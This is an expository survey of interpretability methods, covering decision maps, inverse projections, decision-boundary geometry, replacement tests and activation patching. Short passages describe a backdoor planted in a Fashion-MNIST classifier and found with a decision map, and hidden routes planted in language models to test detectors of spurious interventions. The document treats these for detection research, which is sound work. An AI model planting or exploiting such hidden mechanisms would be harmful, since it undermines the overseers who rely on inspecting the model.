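When a point's class differs from that of its neighbours in the picture, the disagreement is easier to investigate with predicted labels than with true ones. *KG-Neighbor* (2026) points out that a mismatch in true labels doesn't by itself show which class is correct, and that an ambiguous input may have more than one valid label. Predicted labels avoid this problem because they record what the model answered. If the point's neighbours in embedding space share its prediction, the layout has placed it among the wrong points. If they don't, the point may lie close to the decision boundary, or the distances around it may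 reflect features that the readout ignores.

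## Colouring the plane with the model's predictions

Decision agreement uses the model's predictions only at the plotted points, so the white space between them, where readers tend to imagine the decision boundary, shows nothing about the model. A *decision map* fills this space by colouring every pixel by the class the model predicts for it. To get a prediction, the software has to choose an input for each pixel, and most problems with decision maps come from this choice.

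### How to make a decision map

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Project the data to two dimensions, for example with t-SNE or UMAP.
2. Train an *inverse projection*, a function that takes a position in the picture and returns a vector the model can process.
3. Lay a grid of pixels over the picture, such as 500 by 500.
4. Use the inverse projection to turn each pixel's position into a vector.
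5. Run the model on that vector.
6. Colour the pixel by the predicted class. Some maps also use brightness to show how confident the model is.

If *P*(*x*) is the position of input *x* and *P*⁻¹ is the inverse projection, training usually minimises the average of ‖*P*⁻¹(*P*(*x*)) − *x*‖ over the data. *P*⁻¹ isn't a true inverse, because two inputs can share a position and most positions have no input. An empty position has no correct output to train on, so the output of *P*⁻¹ there is an estimate based on the surrounding points.

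Most published decision maps start from raw inputs, such as image pixels. The procedure also works for embeddings, in which case only the readout has to process the vectors.

A decision map can reveal a problem that neighbourhood-preservation scores don't detect. In the three-coordinate example, the PCA plot keeps *a* and *b* but loses *s*. An inverse projection can recover *a* and *b* from a position, but its best estimate of *s* is roughly the average, close to 0. The decision boundary is also at *s* = 0, so tiny errors in the estimate determine the colours. The map would be a single colour, or two colours with an arbitrary line between them, and about half of the 500 points would lie on the wrong colour.

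Three methods, DBM (short for "decision boundary map"), SDBM and DeepView, differ mainly in the first two steps.

| Method | Projection | Inverse projection | Does the layout depend on the classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBM | Usually UMAP or t-SNE | NNinv, a neural network trained on pairs of positions and original vectors | No |
| SDBM | SSNP, a neural network that learns both directions together | Also SSNP | No |
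| DeepView | UMAP with a distance taken partly from the classifier | Weighted average of learned vectors | Yes |

With DBM and SDBM, two classifiers trained on the same data get the same layout and only the colours differ. DeepView makes a new layout for each classifier. Its inverse projection sends position *y* to

[Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(*y*)θᵢ / σᵢ] / [Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(*y*) / σᵢ],

where θᵢ is a vector learned for data point *i*, σᵢ is a bandwidth, and the weight *w*ᵢ(*y*) falls with distance on the page, as in UMAP. A pixel between several points therefore gets a blend of their vectors.

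### Checking the map where there are data

Schulz and colleagues test a map by checking whether the pixel under each data point has the class the model predicts for that point. They turn the point's position on the map back into an image with the inverse projection, then compare the model's prediction for this image with its prediction for the original. They fitted DeepView to 70% of the points and scored these and the remaining 30% separately.

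| Dataset | Score at fitted points | Score at held-out points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 83.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 98.6% | 95.0% |

The CIFAR-10 plot had only 300 images, so 83.3% corresponds to 75 of the 90 held-out images. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be between about 74% and 90%.

The held-out score is more informative because some inverse projections, such as those based on radial basis functions (RBF), return every fitted point exactly. In the three-coordinate example, an RBF inverse would score 100% on the 500 fitted points but recover the right *s* for only about half of new points.

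Schulz and colleagues treat the held-out score as a measure of accuracy in areas without data, which overstates what the score measures. Held-out images come from the same collection as the fitted ones, so most of them should land in the same areas. The gaps between clusters contain no original images to compare with. Neither score therefore measures accuracy in the areas that a decision map adds to a scatter plot.

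### Finding a backdoor

The inverse projection generates an image for any pixel, so an analyst can look at what the model responds to in each part of the map. Schulz and colleagues used this to trace the backdoor in their Fashion-MNIST network. They generated images for several pixels in the area where trousers and bags were unexpectedly close together. One image showed ordinary trousers, while others showed bags with the planted pattern that the network also classified as trousers.

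An analyst could have found the same pattern by looking at the misclassified bags directly, although the map did show where to look. The map also relied on the 20 plotted images with the pattern. Without them, the inverse projection would have had no bags with the pattern to blend, and the map would almost certainly not have revealed the backdoor. Someone who suspects a backdoor may have only clean images to plot.

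On the CIFAR-10 map, Schulz and colleagues found a small pocket of "car" inside the region for ships. The pocket surrounded an image they had altered slightly to fool the network. The images they generated in and around the pocket looked much alike, but the predicted class changed from ship to car and back.

In *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps*, Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues (2019) give three possible explanations for small islands like this one. The projection may have put the points in the wrong place, similar inputs may really belong to different classes, or the classifier may have made a mistake. The map looks the same in all three cases. An analyst can check the first explanation by looking at the points' neighbours in the original space, and can use true labels to tell the other two apart.

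### When the map makes a good model look bad

In *ShapDBM*, Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026) trained a network to 95.3% accuracy on the SVHN photographs of house numbers. They made a decision map from the pixel values, using t-SNE and NNinv. Only 25.3% of the images lay on a map pixel of their own predicted class, and the map consisted mostly of small fragments. Someone who saw only this map could easily think the network had learned very little.

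Pixel distances are the likely cause. In experiments by Rauber and colleagues, a t-SNE plot of raw SVHN pixels grouped the digits only slightly better than chance. t-SNE therefore scattered each class across the plane, where the inverse projection had to produce a different digit every few pixels.

Watkin and colleagues solve this problem by projecting *Shapley values*, which measure how much each input feature contributes to the model's output for a particular input. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time.

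Suppose a model's score for a class is 0.1 with neither of two features, 0.5 with only A, 0.2 with only B, and 0.9 with both. Adding A raises the score by 0.4 if A comes first and by 0.7 if it comes second, so A's Shapley value is the average, 0.55. B's is 0.25, and the two values add up to the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

Calculating Shapley values exactly would require the model's output for every subset of features, which isn't feasible for images, so Watkin and colleagues used an approximation called DeepExplainer. They ran t-SNE on the Shapley values instead of the pixels. The inverse projection still had to return images, because the network can't process Shapley values.

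The table compares the two kinds of map on three datasets. CIFAR-4 contains the aeroplanes, cats, deer and ships from CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the model | Score of the pixel map | Score of the Shapley map |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-4 | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

These scores were computed on the images used to train the inverse projection, so they are comparable to DeepView's scores at fitted points, not to its lower held-out scores.

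The Shapley map was far better for SVHN but slightly worse for the other two datasets. MNIST digits already form good groups by pixel distance, so the Shapley map had little to improve. Many areas between its clusters took the colour of the digit 8, including some that contained images of the digit 3.

The CIFAR-4 result shows that a better layout doesn't guarantee a better map. The Shapley layout separated the classes more clearly than the pixel layout, but its map coloured a large cluster of aeroplanes as ships because the inverse projection didn't return images that the network recognised as aeroplanes. Neither the Shapley map nor the pixel map returned images that resembled the originals. With all ten classes of CIFAR-10, Watkin and colleagues' first maps scored below 20%.

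Watkin and colleagues argue that poor reconstructions are not a problem, because a decision map should show how the model behaves and not what the data look like. They also see an advantage in testing the model further from the data. But how a network classifies an unrecognisable blur is weak evidence of how it classifies photographs, which is usually what the map's reader wants to know.

Shapley values are computed from the model's outputs, so ShapDBM's layout depends on the model's behaviour, as DeepView's does. The tidy zones on ShapDBM's SVHN map therefore aren't evidence that the network's embeddings form equally tidy groups.

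### What the SVHN map suggested

On the Shapley map of SVHN, the digits 3 and 7 each had several separate zones, which differed in whether the digit was bright on a dark background or the reverse. Watkin and colleagues filtered the images of these two digits to keep only the edges, then trained a new network. Accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.65 when Rauber and colleagues filtered every class.

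It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the map. If the 3s and 7s were selected from the test images by their true class, the selection already reveals that each image shows one of these two digits. In use, images can't be selected this way, because nobody knows which digit an image shows before the network classifies it.

Watkin and colleagues also conclude that Rauber and colleagues were wrong to see a split by brightness in every digit, and attribute the mistake to overlapping points in the earlier plot. However, Rauber and colleagues plotted hidden activations while Watkin and colleagues plotted Shapley values, and a digit could be split in one space but not the other.

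ShapDBM is also slow. The full SVHN map took about 21 hours and the CIFAR-4 map about 5, most of it spent calculating Shapley values. *Computing fast and accurate maps for explaining classification models* (Wang, Grosu and Telea, 2025) reports that other decision maps take from tens of seconds to tens of minutes. A map of 10,000 SVHN images took about 3 hours and scored 86.2%, slightly higher than the full map, so using a sample seems sensible.

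### Every map shows a single surface

A decision map with a perfect score at every data point would still leave out most of the model's behaviour. Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, found that DBM, SDBM and DeepView each show the model only on a two-dimensional surface in the data space. As a point moves smoothly across the map, its inverse projection moves across this surface, which is like a bent sheet of paper in a room. The model assigns a class to every point in the room, but the map shows only the points on the sheet. The map's boundaries are the curves where the sheet cuts the model's decision boundaries.

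This makes distances on a map unreliable even without distortion. Suppose a class fills a ball of radius 1, and the surface is a flat plane that passes 0.5 from the ball's centre. The map shows the class as a disc of radius 0.87. An input at the centre of the disc appears to be 0.87 from the class boundary, but the nearest point on the boundary is 0.5 away, outside the plane. If the plane passed 1.1 from the ball's centre, the class would not appear on the map at all.

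To see the surfaces directly, Wang and Telea used three-dimensional data, consisting of three measurements of each of 100 iris flowers from two species. They trained six kinds of classifier to tell the species apart, and found each classifier's real boundary by calculating its prediction at every point of a 150 × 150 × 150 grid. They then drew the surfaces of the three map methods in the same space.

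The surfaces cut the real boundaries roughly at right angles. The maps showed some general properties of the classifiers, such as whether a boundary was smooth or jagged, but they could miss whole regions. For example, the decision tree assigned one species to two separate blocks of the space. Only DBM's map showed two separate zones for that species, probably because the other surfaces missed one of the blocks.

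Even DBM's success depended on the projection. A follow-up, *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (Wang and Telea, 2025), repeated the test with six inverse projections, but built DBM on multidimensional scaling instead of UMAP. None of the six maps showed the split.

Because the surface is continuous, a connected zone on the map lies within one connected region of the data space, unless the zone has gaps too narrow for the pixels to show. Separate zones on the map can also belong to one region, just as a flat slice through a horseshoe can show two separate discs. The separate zones for bright and dark digits on the SVHN map, for example, could be parts of one region that joins up away from the surface.

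### Smooth and crumpled surfaces

For data with more than three dimensions, Wang and Telea estimated how many dimensions each map covers. For each pixel, they took the 120 nearest vectors returned by the inverse projection and counted how many directions held 95% of the variance. For DBM and SDBM, the estimate was 2 almost everywhere, even when the data were 784-pixel images. For DeepView, it averaged 2.20 and reached 9 near some data points, but fell to about 2 there at a higher resolution. DeepView's surface is crumpled, so a neighbourhood that includes several folds can seem to have more dimensions than it does.

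This result wasn't inevitable, because a continuous function of two coordinates can in theory fill a space with more dimensions, as mathematicians have known since Peano described space-filling curves in 1890. None of the methods came close to filling the space.

Crumpling can make a simple classifier look complicated. Logistic regression has a flat boundary, but in Wang and Telea's follow-up, DeepView's map showed it as jagged. Another inverse projection, iLAMP, gave a similar result. DeepView's surface bends to pass close to the data points, so it crosses the flat boundary in many places. DBM and SDBM produce smoother surfaces that pass further from the data.

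An analyst has to choose between these two properties. Wang and Telea recommend the smoother methods, along with UMAP combined with RBF, because their maps are easier to interpret. This counts against DeepView despite its high score at fitted points, which is higher for surfaces that stay close to the data.

They also use *gradient maps*, which show how much the returned vector changes from one pixel to the next. A boundary is less trustworthy where these changes are large, because neighbouring pixels there represent very different inputs. In the DBM and SDBM maps, the largest changes tended to follow the decision boundaries, which readers care about most.

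Adding dimensions to the picture would not solve the problem. Wang and Telea gave DBM and SDBM up to 25 coordinates instead of two. The vectors that the methods returned covered more dimensions at first, but the gain soon levelled off. For most of the datasets, the vectors never covered as many dimensions as the data.

### Moving the surface

Wang's doctoral thesis, *Enhanced Decision Maps for Exploring Classification Models* (2025), proposes letting the user move the surface. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) describes how this "loss-controlled inverse projection" works.

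LCIP learns to encode the information that a projection loses. An encoder network turns each input into a code of 16 numbers, and a decoder learns to rebuild the input from the code and the input's position in the plot. A third network learns to predict the position from the code, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail, so that the code mostly contains information that the position lacks. For a t-SNE plot of MNIST, the code explained about 1% of the variation in position with this training and 89% without it.

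For a pixel with no data point, LCIP interpolates a code from the points around it. This produces a surface much like those of other methods. To move it, the user picks a source position *y*ₛ in the picture and a data point as a target. LCIP then changes the code *c*(*y*) at each position *y* to

*c*(*y*) + α · exp(−‖*y* − *y*ₛ‖² / 2σ²) · (*c*ₜ − *c*ₛ),

where *c*ₛ and *c*ₜ are the codes of the source and the target. The user sets α with a slider to pull the surface towards the target or, with a negative value, push it away. A larger σ moves a wider area. The map's colours then show the model's predictions on the new surface.

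In the three-coordinate example, the code could hold *s*. If the target is at *s* = 1 and σ is large, pulling the surface towards the target would turn the map one colour, and pushing the surface away would turn the map the other colour. The user would see that the decision depends on something the plot doesn't show.

Wang and colleagues found that sweeping the surface towards one target raised the number of dimensions covered from about 2 to about 3. That is still a small part of a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the user has to decide where to look. They demonstrated the method for decision maps only on an artificial dataset with three dimensions and six classes, and they haven't shown that moving the surface reveals anything about a real image classifier that a fixed map would miss.

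The rest of their evaluation concerns the generated images, which also matter for decision maps because predictions for unrealistic inputs aren't very informative. In a study with 15 people, participants correctly judged whether an animal face was real or generated only about 40% of the time. However, LCIP produced only the codes for these faces. StyleGAN2, a separate generator trained on animal faces, turned the codes into images, and much of their realism probably comes from it.

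### Measuring the boundary without a projection

An analyst can measure how close an input is to the decision boundary without a map. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) search for the boundary directly in the space of pixel values. They first look for the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. They then repeat the search for up to 50 directions, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. They also measure the distance to the boundary in random directions between these.

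They did this for 100 test images from CIFAR-10. They tested two network designs, each with ordinary training and with *adversarial training*, which adds images altered to fool the network. The table shows the accuracy of one design after changes of different lengths along the first and tenth directions.

| Length of change | Ordinary training, first direction | Ordinary training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, first direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
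|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |

Each image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.25, spread evenly, would alter each value by only about one of the 255 steps in a typical image file. Yet a change of this length along any of the first ten directions made the ordinary network misclassify most images. This network was the more accurate one on unaltered images, so measuring accuracy did not reveal how close its decision boundary was.

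The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added directions. They conclude that the boundary is close to ordinary images throughout large subspaces, not just at isolated points. The training method affected the boundary's distance and shape much more than the network design or test accuracy did. Since their search is approximate, the nearest boundary may be closer than they measured.

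They also measured how sharply the boundary bends. The *principal curvatures* at a point on the boundary describe how much it bends in each direction along it, with 0 meaning flat. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter. For both kinds of training, the boundary bent much more in the directions found by the search than in random ones, so testing only random directions would make it look flatter than it is.

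Paiton and colleagues draw flat, two-dimensional cross-sections through a single image, with axes chosen to include nearby parts of the boundary. Distances in these pictures are exact, unlike those in a decision map. The pictures also show the area close to the boundary, which none of the map methods deliberately samples, as Wang and Telea note. However, each picture is only one slice and doesn't show how the image relates to the rest of the dataset.

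The boundary's distance and curvature don't show which feature a decision depends on either. A network that relied on Birchfield's white square could have a boundary just as flat and just as far from its training images as one that recognised wheels. The directions may offer a clue, because each is a pattern of pixel changes that an analyst can look at. If the smallest change that switched the prediction from "automobile" to "cat" mainly erased the white square, that would be good evidence that the network relied on it.

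## Feeding the reduced representation back into the model

A researcher can test more directly whether a model uses what a plot shows by giving the model only that information. The researcher replaces each embedding with the part the projection keeps, runs the readout on the replacement, and counts how many predictions stay the same. The test uses the embeddings of real inputs, so it needs no invented images. Unlike decision agreement, it also changes something inside the model.

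### Keeping the displayed plane or removing it

For PCA, the replacement is exact. With *u*₁ and *u*₂ for the two plotted directions and *m̄* for the average embedding, as before, it is

*z*ₖₑₑₚ = *m̄* + (*u*₁ · (*z* − *m̄*))*u*₁ + (*u*₂ · (*z* − *m̄*))*u*₂.

The two numbers in brackets are the point's coordinates in the picture. Everything else about the input takes its average value. The reverse test removes the displayed plane and keeps the rest:

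*z*ᵣₑₘ = *z* − (*u*₁ · (*z* − *m̄*))*u*₁ − (*u*₂ · (*z* − *m̄*))*u*₂.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) looks for the direction that controls the language a model writes in, and uses the same formula to remove a single direction. It also compares shifts along that direction with shifts of the same length in random directions. The removal test needs a similar control, because any large enough change to an embedding may flip a prediction.

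In the three-coordinate example, keeping only *a* and *b* sets *s* to its average, which is close to 0, for every input. All 500 inputs then get the same predicted class, and about half of the predictions match the original ones, as expected by chance. Removing *a* and *b* leaves *s* unchanged and changes no predictions. The plot therefore fails this test, although it passed nearly every test of neighbourhood preservation. If the network multiplies *s* by 1,000, the results are reversed because *s* becomes the first PCA direction.

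The agreement score needs a baseline here too, because it can be high even when the model assigns every reduced embedding to the same class. Agreement then equals that class's share of the original predictions, which could be 90%. Both tests are worth running, because the result of one doesn't determine the result of the other.

| Keeping only the plane | Removing the plane | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
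| Predictions survive | Predictions change | The decision depends on what the plot shows |
| Predictions change | Predictions survive | The decision depends on what the plot leaves out |
| Predictions survive | Predictions survive | Both parts hold enough information on their own |
| Predictions change | Predictions change | The decision needs both parts together |

Even when most predictions stay the same, the ones that change may be the important ones. In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, Du and Ma (2026) simplified the readout instead of the embedding. They replaced the final decoder of a text generator with a linear map, which chose the same token 97.17% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated among numbers and rare words. Du and Ma then corrected half of the disagreements in each text. Correcting rare words first improved the text more than correcting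 at random, as scored by another language model. Correcting the tokens that the original decoder had been least sure of first did worse than random. All three methods produced the same rate of agreement with the original decoder, so agreement alone could not have predicted the difference.

### A reduced model that passes only on familiar data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough published use of the replacement test in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They applied it to attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens. An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head takes from that token. Researchers often plot keys and queries as they do embeddings.

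Friedman and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. The models had to choose the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least 10 positions back. One known hand-written solution uses the first layer to calculate each bracket's nesting depth and the second to find the most recent bracket at the same depth. Plots of the trained models' keys and queries seemed to match this solution, since each vector's direction depended on the depth.

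To test the simplified view, they collected second-layer keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences and found their main directions by singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. They then projected every key and query onto the first few directions and ran the rest of the model. In a second version, they clustered the keys and queries and replaced each with the nearest cluster centre.

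With only 4 of the 32 dimensions, the reduced model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on sentences with familiar structures, meaning patterns of opening and closing brackets regardless of their types. On unfamiliar structures, the original model was still almost perfect, but the reduced model often made different predictions. Clustering produced a similar gap.

The original models were about 75% accurate on sentences nested more deeply than any in training. A version reduced to eight dimensions did worse, failing on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. The reduced vectors preserved whether a depth was odd or even, but made exact depths harder to tell apart. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the model may represent deeper nesting along extra directions, which a decomposition fitted to shallower sentences would drop. Another possibility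 is that some features the model needs account for little of the variance, as Lampinen and colleagues found for features that are hard to compute.

The reduced model failed even on ordinary new data. When Friedman and colleagues drew new sentences in the same way as the training data, almost all of them had unfamiliar structures, and the results were nearly identical to those for long sentences with unfamiliar structures. The set the reduced model passed on was unusually easy, because its sentences had familiar structures and at most 30 tokens.

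A third simplification made the opposite error. It gave all of a head's attention to the best-matching key, and this change doesn't depend on any dataset. The simplified model matched the original well except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. There, the original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but still spread too much over others. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have overestimated the original's accuracy on deep nesting.

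### The same gap in computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on models that predict the next character of a computer program. The models had four layers with four attention heads each and were trained on about 202,000 Java functions. The researchers reduced one head at a time and counted only characters that the original model predicted correctly. The reduced models matched the original more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had never seen. This gap was statistically significant at every level of reduction. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, possibly because other clues in real code help to identify the right bracket.

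The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% for Java and as little as 61% for the other languages. That head seemed to copy text from earlier in the function, which requires it to match one exact place.

In another test, models translated simple instructions into commands. There was no clear gap for instructions containing a verb the model had seen only on its own, and a small gap for longer sequences. All of these models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one kind of component at a time. The results show that such gaps occur, but not how large they would be in a big model.

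The replacement test for an embedding plot should therefore include data that differ from the data used to fit the projection. If a researcher fits PCA to scans from one hospital, two directions may be enough to preserve the model's predictions there but not at another hospital. The test set with the white square on half of each class would also serve this purpose for Birchfield's cat-and-car model.

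### No exact way back from t-SNE and UMAP

The replacement test doesn't work directly for t-SNE or UMAP. Their axes aren't fixed directions in the embedding space, so no formula can turn a plotted position back into a vector or remove the plotted information from an embedding. Researchers have to use a substitute test, and each substitute tests a slightly different claim.

To test whether a model sorts its inputs into the groups shown in a plot, a researcher can replace each embedding with the average embedding of its group. If the predictions stay the same, they don't depend on differences within the groups. But a group's average may be unlike any of its members. For example, if the embeddings form a ring, their average lies in the empty middle.

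A learned decoder, such as an inverse projection or a decoder like MEDAL's, can turn each position in the plot back into a vector. The test then depends on the decoder as well as the plot, and it needs held-out inputs for the same reason a decision map does. A weaker decoder returns blurred averages, and the blur may change the predictions.

A researcher can take two groups from the plot, subtract one group's average embedding from the other's, and shift embeddings along the difference. If the predictions change as expected, the difference between the groups can affect the decision. The shift may also create combinations of values that no real input produces.

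The exact test for PCA also has this last problem, because an embedding that keeps two of its original coordinates and has average values for the rest may not resemble any that the model normally produces.

### States the network never normally enters

Swapping coordinates between embeddings can produce a point outside the region they naturally occupy. Suppose that the embeddings of a class fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping coordinates will eventually produce such points for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues also measured three common kinds of intervention on real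 models, and all three moved embeddings away from their natural distribution.

Some of these departures are harmless, such as changes that lie in the null space of all the later layers. Grant and colleagues call others pernicious because they activate a route through the network that natural inputs never use. The model may then give the answer the researcher expected, but for a reason unrelated to its usual decisions. This matters if the researcher wants to explain the model's ordinary predictions, but it may not matter if the goal is only to control the model.

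### The dispute over directions the readout ignores

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a specific way in which an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason. They studied *activation patching*, which runs a model on input *B* but overwrites part of its internal state with values from input *A*. To patch along one direction *v* of length 1, the researcher replaces *z*_B with

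*z*_B + (*v* · *z*_A − *v* · *z*_B)*v*.

Their toy network turns a number *x* into the vector (*x*, 0, *x*), then adds twice the second coordinate to the third, so its output is always *x*. The readout ignores the first coordinate, and the second is 0 for every input, so all the information passes through the third.

Patching from *x* = 5 into *x* = 1 along the third coordinate changes the vector (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5) and the output to 5, as it should. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two coordinates gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 5. This second patch converts part of the difference in the first coordinate, which the readout ignores, into a change in the second, which the network normally never uses. A researcher who saw only the outputs could conclude that the network stores *x* in the first two coordinates.

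Directions taken from an embedding plot can have the same problem, because they follow large differences between embeddings, and much of that difference can lie in the null space.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a drink to someone. The model should name Mary as the recipient. To find where the model stores the order of the two names, they used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns a direction that, when patched, changes the output in a chosen way. They searched the neurons of the eighth layer's MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. This MLP has 3,072 neurons, and at least 2,304 directions in their space have no effect on its output.

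The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's log-odds for the right name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that the log-odds favored the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction DAS found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
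| The direction DAS found in the layer's full output | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than patching the whole block, and most of the effect disappeared without the direction's null-space part. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch created a route that the model doesn't normally use. The direction in the layer's full output kept nearly all of its effect, and they regard it as a faithful representation of name order.

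In January 2024, some of the researchers who developed DAS replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reject the word "illusion" and argue that natural inputs vary along null-space directions too, so even a faithful direction will usually have a null-space part. In the toy network, the third coordinate has a null-space part. When Wu and colleagues remove that part and patch along the rest, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. By this test, the direction that Makelov and colleagues call faithful would be an illusion.

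The 20% figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shorter length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5 and preserves the whole effect. The same happens with the misleading direction, because it points the same way as the other once its null-space part is removed. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this toy network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader objection but not their 20% figure. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the toy network's coordinates would swap the roles of the two directions, but argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

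Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. They regard a patch that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall in log-odds can look large when little has changed. For example, the log-odds fall by about half if the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. The warning is fair, but GPT-2 started from average odds of about 33 to 1, and halving the log-odds brings those down to about 6 to 1. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction need not work for any other fact, and this criticism seems right.

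When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for name order, they got almost the same results: intervening in the layer's full output changed 70% of answers, while intervening in the MLP changed 4%. The two groups therefore disagree more about terminology than about the results. Atticus Geiger, the second author of the reply, is also a co-author of the version of the Makelov paper published in 2024.

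Makelov and colleagues are right to be cautious about claims of how a model ordinarily decides. A successful patch shows that a direction can change the output, but a researcher needs further evidence that natural inputs change the output in the same way. Removing the null-space part is a useful check, though the toy network shows that it isn't decisive.

### Planting hidden routes to test the tests

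Methods for detecting interventions that succeed for the wrong reason are hard to evaluate on a real model, because nobody knows in advance which interventions those are. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden routes to four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The routes stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. After any intervention, Liu and Chen could switch the routes off and see whether the answer changed back. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she".

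An intervention can succeed without using the model's usual mechanism, even when it keeps the embedding close to natural ones. Liu and Chen scored possible warning signs by how often they ranked a wrong-route success above a genuine one, where guessing gives 0.5. Distance to the nearest natural embedding scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the "he" or "she" task and never above 0.62 on either task. Wrong-route successes were often closer to natural embeddings than genuine successes were.

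Liu and Chen's own test instead forces each neuron in later layers back into the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden route pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version did better in some of these cases, but Liu and Chen regard the problem as unsolved.

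DAS was especially likely to find the hidden routes. On the "he" or "she" task, when the routes pushed neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on them. This makes sense because DAS searches for whatever changes the answer. A direction taken from a plot is probably less likely to rely on hidden routes, because nobody has optimised it to change the output.

In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30% on the "is" or "are" task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that carried the genuine signal. The rate should be lower for ordinary interventions. The test does not detect routes that keep every neuron within its usual range, so the true rates could be higher.

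### Interventions on shapes and clusters in language models

Several recent studies have used interventions to test shapes first seen in plots. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" In a PCA plot of a late layer, the embeddings for the seven answers lie in order around a loop.

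To test whether the loop affects the model's answers, they averaged the embeddings for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's embedding with 50 points in turn, either along the curve or along a straight line between two days. The most likely answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday along the curve. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day.

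They also compared distances between embeddings with differences between the model's output probabilities. The table shows the correlations.

| Task | Distance along the curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

In most of these tasks, the shape visible in the plot was a good guide to the model's outputs, but straight-line distance, which PCA tries to preserve, was a poor one. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found something similar in another task, where steering in a straight line pushed the model's predictions away from the target and steering along a fitted curve kept them closer to it.

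This is good evidence that the loop is more than a product of PCA. It doesn't show that the three plotted dimensions are enough for the model, because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curve in 64. The points between the averages are stronger evidence than the averages themselves, since the average embedding for "Wednesday" comes from prompts whose answer is Wednesday, and inserting it would be expected to produce that answer.

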